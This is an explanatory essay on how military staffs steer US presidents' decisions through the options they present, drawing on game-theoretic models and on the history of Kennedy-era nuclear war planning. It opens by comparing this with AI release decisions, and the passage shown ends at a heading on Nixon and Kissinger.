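# How military staffs shape presidents' choices through the options they present, and what this implies for AI release decisions

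## How military options reach a president

The president of the United States is commander in chief and has the legal power to decide on the use of force, but military staffs usually work out the possible courses of action. They give each course a resource estimate, which is a figure for the troops, money, time or casualties it would involve. The list of courses and their estimates is the option menu. Whoever decides which options reach the president, and in what form and order, has agenda control. Scholars and former officials have argued for decades about how far agenda control lets the military steer a choice that belongs by law to an elected civilian. Executives at AI companies are in a comparable position when they rely on papers by a model's developers to decide whether to release it.

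### Who takes part

Under federal law (Title 10 of the U.S. Code), the chain of command runs from the president to the civilian secretary of defense and then to the commander of a combatant command, unless the president directs otherwise. A combatant command is the headquarters responsible for a region or a function, such as US Central Command, which oversaw the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. The Army and the other services organise, train and equip forces, and the combatant commands conduct operations with them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. By statute, one of a commander's primary duties is to produce plans for military contingencies, so most of the detailed planning happens at these headquarters rather than in the Pentagon.

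The Joint Chiefs of Staff are the heads of the armed services plus a chairman and a vice chairman. They advise but do not command. The chairman outranks every other officer, yet the U.S. Code bars the chairman from exercising command over any of the armed forces. The chairman's job is to prepare "military analysis, options, and plans, as the Chairman considers appropriate," to recommend to the president and the secretary of defense. That wording lets the chairman judge which options are worth preparing, which gives the chairman a fair amount of control over the agenda.

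Congress has placed a partial check on this process. Under the U.S. Code (2024 edition), when another member of the Joint Chiefs submits a dissenting opinion, the chairman must present it at the same time as his own advice. The rule covers only the Joint Chiefs, so it gives no such guarantee to a combatant commander who thinks the list of options is too short, or to the commander's planners. In 2016, Congress repealed a provision that had required the chiefs to give advice when the president asked for it.

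The departments meet at the National Security Council. Under Title 50 of the U.S. Code, its members include the president, the vice president and the secretaries of state, defense, energy and the treasury, and the president may invite the chairman of the Joint Chiefs to attend. A civilian heads the council's staff, which coordinates what the departments send in. The statute limits that staff to 200 professionals for all of national security, while Central Command alone employed more than a hundred planners in 2013, according to *Mending the Broken Dialogue* (Davidson, Brooking and Fernandes, 2016). That paper, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, is the fullest account of how the process works in practice.

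These rules settle who has formal authority, the recognised right to decide. Real authority, or effective control over the decision, often rests with whoever holds the information. A president who may order any lawful operation but has seen a worked-out plan for only one has full formal authority but less real authority. Economists have built formal models of this gap. Golby (2017), an Army officer and political scientist, suggests in *Improving Advice and Earning Autonomy* that many military leaders do not grasp how much civilians depend on them for information.

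### From a White House question to a plan

Suppose a civil war breaks out in a country that matters to Washington, and the president wants to know what the military could do. The question goes first to the National Security Council staff, who may phone a general at the relevant command. Some officers answer right away. Others are uneasy about giving operational advice informally and ask for a formal tasking, in which the president tasks the secretary of defense, who then tasks the combatant commander.

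Davidson and colleagues describe the next steps that military doctrine prescribes. The Joint Staff, which works for the chairman, reviews and refines the secretary's directive and sends it to the combatant command. The command's planning directorate analyses the mission, then develops and compares courses of action. The commander sends the Joint Staff a recommended course with potential alternatives. The Joint Staff checks the plan against the forces and equipment available worldwide, because regional planners do not see what other regions need, and civilians in the secretary's office assess it with the command. Once the secretary approves the plan, it is ready for the White House, where a committee of the departments' deputy heads will often discuss it before the department heads and the president do.

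By law, the chain of command runs directly from the secretary to the commander, but doctrine, which the chairman approves, puts the chairman's staff between them. The U.S. Code allows for this by letting a president direct that communications pass through the chairman, who gains no command authority as a result. The chairman remains an adviser, but the chairman's staff refines the question on its way to the commander and handles the answer on its way back.

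The secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, or their deputies, typically bring a single position to the White House. Collins (2020) reports this in *Preparing Senior Officers and Their Counterparts for Interagency National Security Decisionmaking*, drawing on his own years on the Joint Staff and in the Pentagon's policy office. A former senior Pentagon official gave Davidson and colleagues the reason: when the secretary's office and the Joint Staff agree, they have two votes, and when they disagree, they cancel each other out. Agreeing beforehand helps the Pentagon win arguments with the State Department, but it also settles a disagreement that might have shown the president a second option.

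### Why the list is often short

Much of the planning time goes into logistics. The Pentagon plans at four levels of detail. A commander's estimate describes possible courses of action in the broadest terms. A base plan adds the forces involved, without exact numbers. Concept plans and operation plans are the less and more detailed versions of a full war plan. Both typically specify which troops move when and what support they need on the way. An option that has come through the whole system should be almost ready to execute.

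Doctrine asks commanders for several courses of action, but it is hard to work out several very different plans in a hurry while also keeping the plan for Korea up to date. In a sudden crisis, planners start from an existing plan if there is one, and otherwise begin an expedited effort. According to Davidson and colleagues, planners commonly produce one preferred course of action, worked out thoroughly, with less detailed "high" and "low" variants. Senior civilians may wait weeks for this work. Planners hardly consider alternative objectives, so the president can choose the scale of the plan but will struggle to find a different one.

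General Martin Dempsey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs under Barack Obama, described how officers develop options in an interview that Collins quotes. They start with a clear objective and build a campaign to reach it. They develop a high-risk, a medium-risk and a low-risk course, then "pick the middle risk option and execute." Officers learn this method when they are junior and use it at every level of command. To an outsider, the resulting list looks just like one rigged to favor the middle option.

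Staffs also screen options before anyone outside sees them. Collins lists three tests: suitability (whether the option will do the job), feasibility (whether the means exist) and acceptability (whether the public and allies will accept it). The Pentagon can be reluctant to offer an option that has not passed all three. Acceptability is at least partly a political judgment, and officers make it before any politician sees the option.

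Resource estimates made in good faith also tend to run high. Regional planners request forces on the assumption, often mistaken, that their region will come first. Officers take it as basic that sending more troops makes each one safer, whereas civilians may assume that exposing fewer troops to combat means fewer casualties. *Risk Friction* (2017), from the Washington think tank CNAS, links this difference in risk tolerance to a charge civilians have made under several administrations, that commanders inflate their figures to avoid operations they dislike. When civilians press for a number before the planners have finished, military advisers answer as conservatively as possible. A former State Department official told Davidson and colleagues, "The military will give you two options: nonintervention or World War III."

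### The circular problem

Davidson (2013), in *Civil-Military Friction and Presidential Decision Making*, argued that the friction between presidents and generals has institutional and cultural roots, though newspapers and memoirs often attribute it to personalities. The military planning process assumes a kind of civilian guidance that presidents do not give, so it fails to produce the creative options they need.

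In the 2016 paper, she and her co-authors call this a chicken-and-egg dilemma. Before they plan, officers want a stated goal, or "end state", which is the situation the operation should bring about. The president cannot sensibly pick a goal without knowing what each option would require and what it risks. Both requests are reasonable, but each side needs the other's answer first. Dempsey said there was almost no chance that an elected official would begin with a well-defined objective, because a politician's first instinct is to ask what the options are.

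Different attitudes to timing add to the tension between civilians and officers. Feaver and Kohn (2021) observe in *Civil-Military Relations in the United States* that civilians decide as late as they can to keep the president's choices open, while officers want an early decision so that they have longer to prepare. Civilians suspect officers who are slow to produce alternatives of dragging their feet, and officers feel that civilians who are slow to set objectives are gambling with lives. Davis writes in *The End of End State* that political decisions involve embracing ambiguity, whereas military planners try to eliminate it.

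A former official from George W. Bush's council staff gave Davidson and colleagues an extreme example. Bush was agonising over whether to intervene to stop the mass killing in Darfur, in western Sudan. His military advisers refused to discuss options without a formal tasking. Civilian officials assumed that a formal tasking would leak at once, and the tasking never came. Sometimes the White House goes further and forbids planning for a sensitive contingency, then asks for a plan when the crisis arrives. One retired senior officer described the military's reply: "we don't have a plan because you prevented us from planning!"

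So a staff can produce a narrow list of options without intending to manipulate the president. It is harder to say how often this is the explanation. Davidson and colleagues rely heavily on memoirs and on interviews with former officials, many of them unnamed. These sources are good evidence that the mechanism exists but poor evidence of how common it is. Golby notes that some officers do limit options or withhold information to shape the outcome. A president would struggle to tell the two cases apart, because an honest staff in a hurry and a staff with a favourite option would both produce one developed plan with a larger and a smaller version.

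Davidson and colleagues propose a first round of rough options before detailed planning begins. These would cover several distinct outcomes, with approximate forces, costs and risks for each. This would probably make the process less circular, but officers have reasons to resist it. A rough option may turn out to be unworkable, and if word gets out that one adviser mentioned it, the Pentagon can end up committed to a risky operation that nobody has examined.

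### What the civilian should do about it

Officers mostly learn Samuel Huntington's view, from *The Soldier and the State* (1957), that civilians should decide policy, the military should decide how to carry it out, and each should respect the other's sphere. On this view, a president who keeps questioning the military's plan is meddling. Admirers of the theory point to the Gulf War of 1991, when the White House left the campaign to General Norman Schwarzkopf and the ground war lasted a hundred hours. But Schwarzkopf went into the ceasefire talks without clear guidance from Washington. He agreed to let Iraq keep flying helicopters, and the Iraqi army was then able to kill thousands of Shia and Kurdish rebels. Golby objects more generally that the line between the two spheres is nearly impossible to find, and that Huntington's theory may fit only a few cases in American history.

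In *Supreme Command* (2002), Eliot Cohen holds up Lincoln, Clemenceau and Churchill as models because they questioned their generals closely and sometimes dictated military action. He calls the right relationship an "unequal dialogue," in which officers speak freely and the civilian has the last word. All three leaders won their wars, which is better evidence that hard questioning is compatible with success than that it causes success. Donald Rumsfeld, secretary of defense before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, was as hands-on as any of them. He got the long-standing plan for 385,000 troops down to 145,000, with 130,000 in reserve, through what Davidson and colleagues describe as a constant negotiation. They judge the exchange one-sided and the force too small for what followed.

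In Peter Feaver's principal-agent model, the president is a principal who must work through an agent, the military, that has its own preferences and knows more about the job. Civilians have authority because voters chose them, not because they are wiser, so they have what Feaver calls a right to be wrong. Feaver and Kohn argue that this right includes hearing viable options that fit the president's preferences, even when officers are sure the idea is bad, if only to see how hard it would be. On this view, officers who leave an unwise option off the list breach their duty. Payne (2023), in *Bargaining with the Military*, considers principal-agent models more realistic than the older theories but finds that they explain little about presidents' own strategies. Scholars still dispute whether officers restrict presidents' choices or presidents choose deference, accepting military judgment instead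 of testing it.

Recent chairmen have used the phrase "best military advice" for what they owe the president. Read charitably, it means candid professional judgment, but Feaver and Kohn report that civilians can hear a threat in it. "Best" implies that there is only one such piece of advice, and if the president rejects it and it leaks, critics can quote it against the president. Golby and Karlin (2018), in *Why "Best Military Advice" is Bad for the Military*, consider the idea a problem for both civilians and the military. According to the Niskanen Center's summary of their article, they find no basis for it in statute or doctrine. The U.S. Code instead has the chairman inform the president, as the chairman considers appropriate, of "the range of military advice and opinion."

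### Ways a menu can steer

Throwaway options and leaks take a deliberate act by somebody. The other methods below can also arise from the ordinary process.

- **Omission:** the president cannot choose what nobody presents, and James Steinberg, a deputy national security adviser to Bill Clinton, recalled that in the late 1990s the chairman "simply did not want to provide options" against terrorist groups such as al-Qaeda.
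- **Throwaway options:** staff list alternatives they do not expect anyone to choose, as in the Vietnam papers that Leslie Gelb and Richard Betts, quoted in The National Interest's *"Option C" and Other Gimmicks* (2013), found "loaded with false options."
- **Resource estimates:** a large figure can sink an option and a small one can sell it.
- **A bleak forecast for inaction:** the worse the default outcome, meaning what happens if the president picks none of the options, the better everything else on the list looks.
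- **Timing:** an option that arrives just before a deadline leaves no time to ask for another.
- **Leaks:** once the press has the military's recommendation, rejecting it costs the president politically, and even the implied threat of a leak can work as a veto.

Presidents cannot protect themselves simply by discounting what planners tell them. A former White House official quoted in the same National Interest article said that if planners believe a mission needs 50,000 troops and expect the White House to cut every number in half, they will ask for 100,000. This padding justifies the White House's suspicion, and a planner who honestly asks for the 50,000 needed gets only 25,000.

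## Why the author of a list of options has power over the choice

A planner who pads a troop estimate exploits the White House's ignorance of what the mission needs. But a staff that controls the president's options can also influence his decision without misleading him about anything. Two political economists explained why in the 1970s, with American school budgets and public works in mind.

### An offer the president can only accept or refuse

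*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) analyses local referendums in which a public body proposes a level of spending and residents vote yes or no. It assumes that this body, called the agenda setter, wants to spend as much as it can. If rival proposals could reach the ballot, competition would push spending towards what the median voter wants. With a single proposal, voters can only choose between it and a fallback that the law usually fixes in advance, such as last year's budget or no budget at all. The setter therefore asks for the largest sum that a majority still prefers to the fallback.

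The arithmetic is simplest with one decision-maker instead of an electorate. Suppose a president wants to send 15,000 extra troops to a war and his staff wants to send 40,000. If he rejects the staff's proposal, the default is that no extra troops go. He prefers numbers closer to 15,000, and 5,000 too many is as bad to him as 5,000 too few. These numbers are illustrative and do not model any real review, including the 2009 review over Afghanistan.

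The president's ideal is to send 15,000 troops, so sending none and sending 30,000 are equally far from what he wants. Assuming he says yes when he is indifferent, he will accept any offer up to 30,000, so the staff proposes 30,000. He ends up sending twice as many troops as he wanted, although nobody lied to him and he was free to refuse.

Let *p* be the president's ideal number of troops and *s* the staff's. Let *L* be the distance between *p* and the president's best alternative to the staff's offer. He accepts offers up to *p* + *L*, so the staff gets the smaller of *p* + *L* and *s*. The table varies the assumptions behind *L*.

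| Situation | *L* | Largest offer he accepts | What the staff gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| The default is no extra troops | 15,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| A rival adviser tables 20,000 | 5,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| The default is 10,000 extra troops | 5,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| The staff persuades him that sending no one is as bad as missing his ideal by 40,000 | 40,000 | 55,000 | 40,000 |
| The same bleak forecast, but a rival tables 20,000 | 5,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |

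A rival adviser helps the president even if the rival's option isn't quite what he wants. If his ideal is 15,000, an offer of 10,000 would restrain the staff just as well as one of 20,000, because both miss by 5,000. The rival's option also protects him from a bleak forecast, since he no longer has to compare the staff's proposal with doing nothing. But he must be able to carry out the rival's option, and most of the people who can write a workable military plan work for the military.

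The forecast for inaction has a strong influence on the choice when it has no rival. The president in the fourth row would accept as many as 55,000 troops, and the staff stops at 40,000 only because it does not want more. A less dire forecast would also have secured 40,000, since the staff only had to persuade him that inaction was as bad as missing his ideal by 25,000. The staff need not be cynical to do this. Romer and Rosenthal's typical setter is a professional such as a school superintendent, who "may quite sincerely believe" that the community needs the service.

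### Why a bad default helps the staff

Romer and Rosenthal's main result is that the worse the fallback, the more the setter can get approved. In one of their examples, a highway department wants to replace an old bridge. If the department controls the agenda, the size of the new bridge depends on the condition of the old one, because residents with a crumbling bridge will vote for an extravagant replacement rather than keep what they have. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis suggests that the best size for the new bridge does not depend on the old one's condition.

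They also proposed a test of the model. Oregon let each school district spend up to a limit without a vote, and that limit depended on the district's finances in 1916. The model predicts that districts with lower limits will spend more, other things being equal, because their voters face something close to closed schools if they reject the board's budget.

So a rule meant to restrain an agency can strengthen it. Romer and Rosenthal warned that zero-base budgeting, under which a programme has to justify its whole budget afresh, might raise spending on programmes that legislators were unwilling to lose. The third row of the table shows the same effect with troops. Staff have less power over a president who will send 10,000 anyway if talks with them break down than over one who will send nobody.

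Unlike voters in a referendum, a president can send the proposal back and ask for another. How much this helps depends on how bad it is to wait. Suppose the president could get a plan for his ideal of 15,000 troops next month, but considers a month's delay as bad as missing that ideal by 10,000. Then *L* is 10,000, and the staff can get him to approve 25,000 today. If the war is going so badly that a month's delay seems intolerable, he can only take or leave the first proposal.

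In the model, adding a throwaway option, such as an absurd proposal for 100,000 troops, does not change how the president ranks 15,000 against 30,000. If such options sway real presidents, it must be because people do not choose the way the model assumes. Laboratory experiments on middle options try to find out whether people depart from it in this way.

### A staff that has to guess

Romer and Rosenthal's setter knows exactly what the voters will accept. A staff often has to guess, so a single ambitious proposal might be refused. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (2020) analyses a proposer who does not know the ideal outcome of the person who can veto. The default is 0 and the proposer's ideal is 1. Under fairly common assumptions, the proposer does best to offer a range of options from some floor up to 1 and let that person pick one or reject them all.

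How low the proposer sets the floor depends on how much change he thinks the person with the veto wants. If he thinks she probably wants only a small change, he may do best to offer every option between the default and his own ideal, and she then often gets exactly what she wants. A self-interested staff may therefore offer a president a wide range of options because it is unsure what the president wants.

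This gives presidents a reason to withhold the clear objective that planners want. In the model, a president who announces the outcome he wants most shows the staff how far it can push him. But the model doesn't justify saying nothing, because it assumes that options take no effort to prepare, and real ones can take weeks.

### Approving what one cannot check

The president in the troop example lacked alternatives, but he knew what each number of troops would mean. Real presidents often lack information too. Bendor and Moe (1985) recount the economist William Niskanen's argument that government bureaus have both advantages over legislators, because they have a near monopoly on knowledge of what their services cost and can present their budgets as take-it-or-leave-it proposals.

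Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, modelled how ignorance affects a superior's authority. A superior and a subordinate face several projects that look identical until someone investigates. Either of them can put effort into investigating, and each learns everything or nothing. At least one project would be very bad for the superior, so she will not pick blindly. If she has learned the facts, she chooses her own favourite. If only the subordinate has learned them, he recommends his favourite and she approves it, because their interests overlap enough that his choice is better for her than doing nothing. In that case he has real authority over the decision, even though she keeps formal authority.

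Let *E* be the chance that the superior learns the facts and *e* the chance that the subordinate does. Let *B* be the value to her of her favourite project, and *a* the share of that value she can expect from his favourite. Before subtracting the cost of her own effort, she can expect

*E* × *B* + (1 − *E*) × *e* × *a* × *B*.

The left-hand term covers the cases in which she knows enough to choose for herself. The rest covers the cases in which only he knows enough to choose and she approves what he suggests.

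Closer checking raises *E* and gives her back control. It also lowers *e*, because the subordinate has less reason to gather information if she is likely to overrule him. In an invented example, *B* is 100, *a* is 0.6, and *e* falls by as much as *E* rises. If she never checks, *e* is 1 and she can expect 60. If she checks enough to learn the facts a fifth of the time, she can expect 58.4. If she learns them half the time, she can expect 65. Light checking gives the lowest result of the three because the subordinate learns less and she doesn't learn enough herself to make up for it.

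That result depends on how strongly the subordinate reacts, and Aghion and Tirole show only that checking can help or hurt. A combatant command must by law prepare contingency plans, so hard questions from a White House aide will not stop it from planning. But it might put less thought into options it expects the White House to rewrite.

A superior is more likely to rubber-stamp a proposal when she is overloaded or the decision is urgent. Aghion and Tirole remark that a country's president "really controls only a small number of the decisions" of the executive branch. If investigating means delaying a project that will soon lose its value, the superior looks only briefly or not at all. A subordinate who prefers a different project than she does could therefore gain by submitting it late. Aghion and Tirole suggest that a superior who understands this might treat lateness as a warning and look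 harder.

The subordinate may also have early knowledge that would make the superior's own investigation easier. In the model, he withholds it when their interests differ enough, because an informed superior would overrule him. But if he can prove what he knows, the superior can refuse to approve anything until he shows her that his proposal is not harmful.

### Bias in the design of the alternatives

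A staff can also tilt the choice while designing the options. Suppose a command favours an air campaign and the president leans towards a naval blockade. The command assigns its best planners to the air campaign and whoever is free to the blockade, then describes both plans honestly. By the time the president sees them, the air campaign is the better plan, but only because better planners worked on it.

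*Stacking the Deck* (Bendor, Taylor and Van Gaalen, 1987) models officials who bias the design of alternatives in this way and superiors who anticipate it. Its three models differ in what the official wants. An official who cares only about the mission wants the superior to choose a particular kind of programme, and the superior controls him by rejecting inferior proposals and considering new options from other specialists. An official who cares only about his budget is open to a bargain, so the superior sets incentives in advance that make a biased search less attractive. When the official cares about both, the superior combines incentives with the power to reject.

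How a president can get a better plan depends on the planner's motive. Promising a bigger budget to a general who thinks an operation is wrong will probably not improve his plan for it. Rejecting the plan might, but only if the president can accept the default while waiting for a better one. Few others could do the work instead, since the National Security Council staff is small and not set up to write war plans.

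Bendor and colleagues treat the superior as an active player, which matters for the argument over whether staffs limit presidents' choices. A staff that expects the president to reject a lopsided list has a reason to offer a fairer one. An observer might then see a president approve nearly everything he receives and wrongly conclude that the president has no influence.

### What a wary president can still learn

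The main reply to theories of staff power is that a superior who expects manipulation allows for it. If everyone in the White House knows that the Pentagon asks for too many troops, its requests should not fool anyone. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel 1982) shows how much a decision-maker can still learn from an adviser who wants something different. In its model, only the adviser knows the facts, and the adviser can say anything without penalty because the decision-maker cannot check it. *Signaling Games* (Sobel 2007) gives public spending as a typical application, in which both sides want to spend roughly what a project deserves but the adviser always wants to spend somewhat more.

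In a variation of the troop example, the number that would suit the president best is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 40,000, and only the staff knows it. The staff always wants 4,000 more than that number. If the president believed exact figures, a staff that knew the best number was 10,000 would say 14,000. He would learn to subtract 4,000, so the staff would say 18,000. He would then learn to subtract 8,000, and the staff would raise its figure again, so he could not believe any exact figure for long.

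A staff that wants more troops than the president does can still report truthfully if its report is vague. Suppose "low" means under 12,000 and "high" means anything above. The president sends 6,000, the middle of the low band, when he hears "low", and 26,000 when he hears "high". A staff that knows the right number is 10,000 would like 14,000. Saying "low" gets it 8,000 too few and saying "high" gets it 12,000 too many, so it tells the truth. The dividing line is 12,000 because a staff that knows the right number is 12,000 wants 16,000, which is halfway between the president's two responses.

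Crawford and Sobel proved that in every equilibrium of their model, the adviser in effect reports only which band the truth lies in. An equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour from which neither side gains by departing. The closer the two sides' interests, the more bands there can be. The table applies their model to the troop example and assumes that the two sides settle on the most informative equilibrium. They might not, because there is always another equilibrium in which the president ignores everything the adviser says.

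| Extra troops the staff always wants | What it can credibly report | President's average miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | One of four bands, divided at 4,000, 12,000 and 24,000 | 3,000 |
| 4,000 | One of two bands, divided at 12,000 | 5,800 |
| 10,000 or more | Nothing | 10,000 |

In every row the president sends 20,000 troops on average, the same average he would choose if he knew the facts. The staff's bias makes his decisions less accurate, which hurts the staff too, and it does not get the staff a bigger force in the long run. The bands also widen towards the top, so he learns less from a request for a large force than from a request for a small one.

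Discounting what the staff says works well against padded estimates, provided that the president knows roughly how biased his staff is. Blume, Lai and Lim (2017) point out in their survey *Strategic Information Transmission* that an adviser can easily manipulate someone who takes messages at face value. But discounting works poorly against a short list of options, because it cannot produce a plan that nobody has written. The president who accepted 30,000 troops already knew all the facts, so he had nothing to discount.

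Discounting a proposal because of who chose it can also do harm. *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (2026) describes a proposer who picks one option from a hidden set and offers it to an uninformed responder. In an example with eight options, the offer would benefit both sides about 84% of the time, but the responder's suspicion that the proposer picked it to suit only himself prevents agreement two-thirds of the time. The proposer would gain about 55% by letting chance pick the option. Likewise, if a staff has a reputation for rigging its lists, a president may turn down a plan that would have served them both.

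Theorists disagree about what a superior loses by keeping the decision. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate who might be overruled investigates less. In Deimen and Szalay's (2017) model, the expert chooses what to learn about, and the decision-maker discounts his advice if he studies only what matters to himself. In some circumstances this leads the expert to gather information that is equally useful to both, and the decision-maker then does better by asking for advice than by handing over the decision. So whether a president gains by deferring to his staff may depend on whether the problem is that they do too little work or that they study the wrong things.

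A president can learn more by consulting a second adviser who knows the same facts. If their reports conflict, he can respond in a way that neither of them likes, which gives both a reason to be honest. Blume and colleagues explain that, in theory, this can lead the advisers to reveal everything they know, even when both are biased. When the decision is a single number, such as a troop total, the result depends on rather implausible assumptions about what the president would believe if the reports conflicted. It is more robust when the decision has several dimensions. In both cases the advisers have to speak separately, but the Pentagon usually settles on a single position before it comes to the White House.

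Evidence that the president can check is better still. Sobel describes what happens when an adviser may stay silent but cannot lie, and everyone knows which way it leans. An adviser with the most favourable facts will show them. Silence then suggests that the facts are worse, so an adviser with the next most favourable facts shows those, and so on until all the facts are known. But some claims are easier to prove than others. In Sobel's example, a pianist can prove by playing that she is at least that good, but not that she is no better, because she might be playing badly on purpose. Similarly, a staff can show that 15,000 troops would be enough by producing a workable plan for 15,000. It is much harder to prove that no such plan exists if the president suspects that nobody tried very hard to write one.

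## Nuclear war plans, 1961 to 1991

In September 1961, the Joint Chiefs of Staff warned John F. Kennedy against carrying out only part of their nuclear war plan. Since Truman, the decision to use nuclear weapons had belonged to the president, apart from secret instructions for commanders who could not reach him during an attack. But Kennedy could order only what the forces had prepared, which was a single plan.

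### One plan for every war

Until 1960 the armed services and regional commands planned their own nuclear strikes, often against the same targets. The Single Integrated Operational Plan, or SIOP, replaced these separate plans with one plan for a coordinated attack. Its first version, SIOP-62, took effect in April 1961.

The National Security Archive, a Washington research group that collects declassified documents, has reconstructed how Dwight Eisenhower came to approve the plan. In November 1958 he heard a study that assumed one weapon for every Soviet city of more than 25,000 people. He objected that there was a limit to the devastation human beings could endure, and later asked for a comparison between attacking only military targets and attacking both military targets and cities. The study group favoured attacking both, which it called the "optimum mix", and Eisenhower accepted this as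 the basis for planning in February 1960.

That August Eisenhower gave the drafting of the war plan to a new joint staff in Omaha. Its director was General Thomas Power, who also led the Strategic Air Command, the Air Force's nuclear bomber and missile command. Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the Navy, protested that the Joint Chiefs would struggle to review plans that another agency had written. Supporters of the arrangement pointed to the command's computers, but Burke's staff later found that computers did less than 5% of the targeting work. Eisenhower said the first report on the finished plan "frighten[ed] the devil out of me," but he let the plan go ahead.

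Some of the plan's rigidity came from Eisenhower, who had insisted that it be fully integrated, with all the opening strikes of a war coming at the same time. Kennedy inherited options that his predecessor had authorised, so it was harder for him to tell the planners that they had exceeded their instructions.

### The briefing of 13 September 1961

General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, presented the plan to Kennedy. The text survives as *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)* (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 1961). The planners had started from more than 80,000 potential targets and cut them to 3,729 installations, which they grouped under 1,060 aim points. With full preparation, 2,244 bombers, missiles and other delivery systems would carry 3,267 nuclear weapons to the Soviet Union, China and their allies. The forces on alert could immediately launch 1,685 weapons.

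The plan had 14 numbered options, but they were all the same attack. The number showed how many hours the forces had had to get ready, and therefore how many weapons could go. Kennedy could also carry out the plan in retaliation or pre-emptively, and he could spare the Soviet Union's East European satellites, except for their air defences. In principle he could order the forces not to attack cities directly. Lemnitzer advised against using that freedom, for several reasons:

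- The planners had timed and routed the strikes to support one another, with early weapons clearing a path for later aircraft, so leaving some out would weaken the rest. Nobody could rework the plan quickly once the order had gone out.
- Most weapons that the president held back might not survive to be used later.
- About 800 of roughly 1,000 aim points were military, and many lay near cities. The Soviets might not notice that the United States was sparing their cities, even if Washington told them.
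- Fallout would still kill "many millions", so a purely military attack had "little practical meaning as a humanitarian measure."
- Some Soviet weapons would reach the United States whatever it did.
- After a surprise attack, with communications in ruins, a long list of options would cause confusion.

These are serious arguments, and Lemnitzer had made them before. In May, Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara had asked the chiefs about adding options. Lemnitzer replied in *Memorandum from Gen. Lemnitzer to McNamara, June 15* (1961) that they agreed with greater control in principle, but that limits on targeting had to wait until enough of the force could survive an attack to form a secure reserve. He also called the existing variety of options "sizeable".

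*A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War* (Burr, 2020) reports that the Joint Chiefs expected the full attack to kill 54% of the Soviet population, or about 108 million people, and a further 104 million in China. China would be hit even if it had stayed out of the war. The Omaha staff assigned targets to all the weapons the services made available, without working out how many were needed to meet these goals. Nobody in the Defense Department was responsible for asking whether that was too many.

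A president under attack would therefore have had to choose between killing on this scale and doing nothing. A terrible default outcome normally makes a staff's proposal easier to accept, as with the crumbling bridge in Romer and Rosenthal's model. But this proposal was itself so terrible that White House officials doubted a president would accept it in a crisis over Berlin.

### A smaller attack, drafted in the White House

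The Soviet Union had threatened that summer to hand control of the access routes to West Berlin to East Germany. American plans for reopening the routes called for escalating from small ground operations to general war. Carl Kaysen, a Harvard economist on the White House staff, thought the last step absurd. In *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (1961), finished eight days before Lemnitzer's briefing, he asked whether killing more than half of all Soviet citizens was an appropriate response to the defeat of three divisions on the German border.

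Kaysen sketched an alternative to show that one might be feasible. It was a surprise first strike to destroy the weapons that could reach the United States, while keeping most of the American force in reserve. He counted 88 aim points: 46 bomber bases, 26 forward bases where bombers would stage, and 16 long-range missile sites. The staging bases could wait for a second wave, which left 62. Since 21 of those were close enough to another for one aircraft to hit both, 41 bombers would be enough. To allow for losing a quarter on the way, he planned to send 55, flying low and widely spread to avoid detection. He estimated that the first raid would kill perhaps fewer than a million people, and probably not much more than 500,000.

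The sketch rested on some very optimistic assumptions. Kaysen called his allowance for losses "quite arbitrary" and admitted that there might be more missile sites than he had counted. The Soviets might spot the bombers in time to launch most of their force. Even a few megatons on American cities could kill between 5 and 13 million people. Kaysen still argued that the real choice might be "between 'go' and SIOP-62", in which case even a risky small attack deserved study.

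Kaysen also explained why he thought the official plan was rigid. Planners expected the Soviets to attack cities whatever the United States did, and hardly considered whether American restraint might encourage Soviet restraint. They tended to define winning as losing a smaller share of people and industry than the enemy. They also worried that a more flexible plan would tempt the Soviets to attack if word of it got out. Official evaluations usually left out damage to the United States and its allies, though planners expected at least 16 million American casualties.

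The memo ended with a draft order for the president to send. The order requested detailed alternative plans, with casualty estimates for both sides and statements of uncertainty, and a progress report by 25 September. Burr (2001), in *New Documents from the Kennedy Administration*, reports that on 19 September Kennedy's military adviser, General Maxwell Taylor, gave him a summary of the study and sent Lemnitzer questions that reflected the president's concerns. Taylor asked whether the forces could avoid striking cities, centres of government, China or Eastern Europe, and whether a limited first strike was feasible. He also asked whether the plan would destroy targets several times over and how a false alarm would affect it.

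Kennedy met Power and Lemnitzer the next day, but no alternative plan appears in the brief surviving record. Power spent part of the meeting disputing intelligence estimates that the Soviets had only about 20 launch pads for long-range missiles. Lemnitzer answered in writing on 11 October. He called SIOP-62 "far better than anything previously in existence", attributed its inflexibility to the shortage of survivable forces, and promised improvements in the next version. Burr reads the reply as a tacit rejection that left Kennedy with no alternative to a massive attack. It is unclear whether Taylor told the president about it.

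A set of questions was weaker than the order Kaysen had drafted, because Lemnitzer could answer questions with reasons, whereas an order would have obliged him to produce a plan, however bad. Kennedy may not have minded much. He was more interested in avoiding nuclear war than in finding a better way to fight one. He was already corresponding privately with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, who dropped his deadline over Berlin on 17 October. The White House strategy for Berlin that autumn nevertheless included "selective nuclear attacks" as a step before general war, although SIOP-62 contained no such option.

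### Five choices for massive retaliation

SIOP-63 took effect in August 1962 and was in force during the Cuban missile crisis. Burr (2007), in *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill*, describes a real attempt to give McNamara what he had asked for. The Joint Chiefs divided the targets into three groups: nuclear forces, other military forces, and cities together with the military targets inside them. They combined these into five main attack options, some of which avoided cities, and required a reserve that could threaten cities later. The Omaha staff counted as many as 4,000 possible courses of action by including every permitted way of withholding strikes.

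An insider quoted by the National Security Archive called the result "five choices for massive retaliation." The guidance required a 90% expectation of severe damage to nuclear sites, so planners usually assigned several weapons to each, and they assigned about 80 to greater Moscow. A president could remove parts of an enormous attack but could not order a small one, so a single plan for a few dozen weapons would have given him more choice than the 4,000 variants did.

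McNamara later said that he could have cut back the strikes in a crisis. He may have been right, but he would have had to improvise with a plan whose planners doubted that central control would survive the first explosions. No White House pressed for a redesign again until 1969, so civilians are partly responsible for those seven years.

### Nixon and Kissinger ask for something smaller

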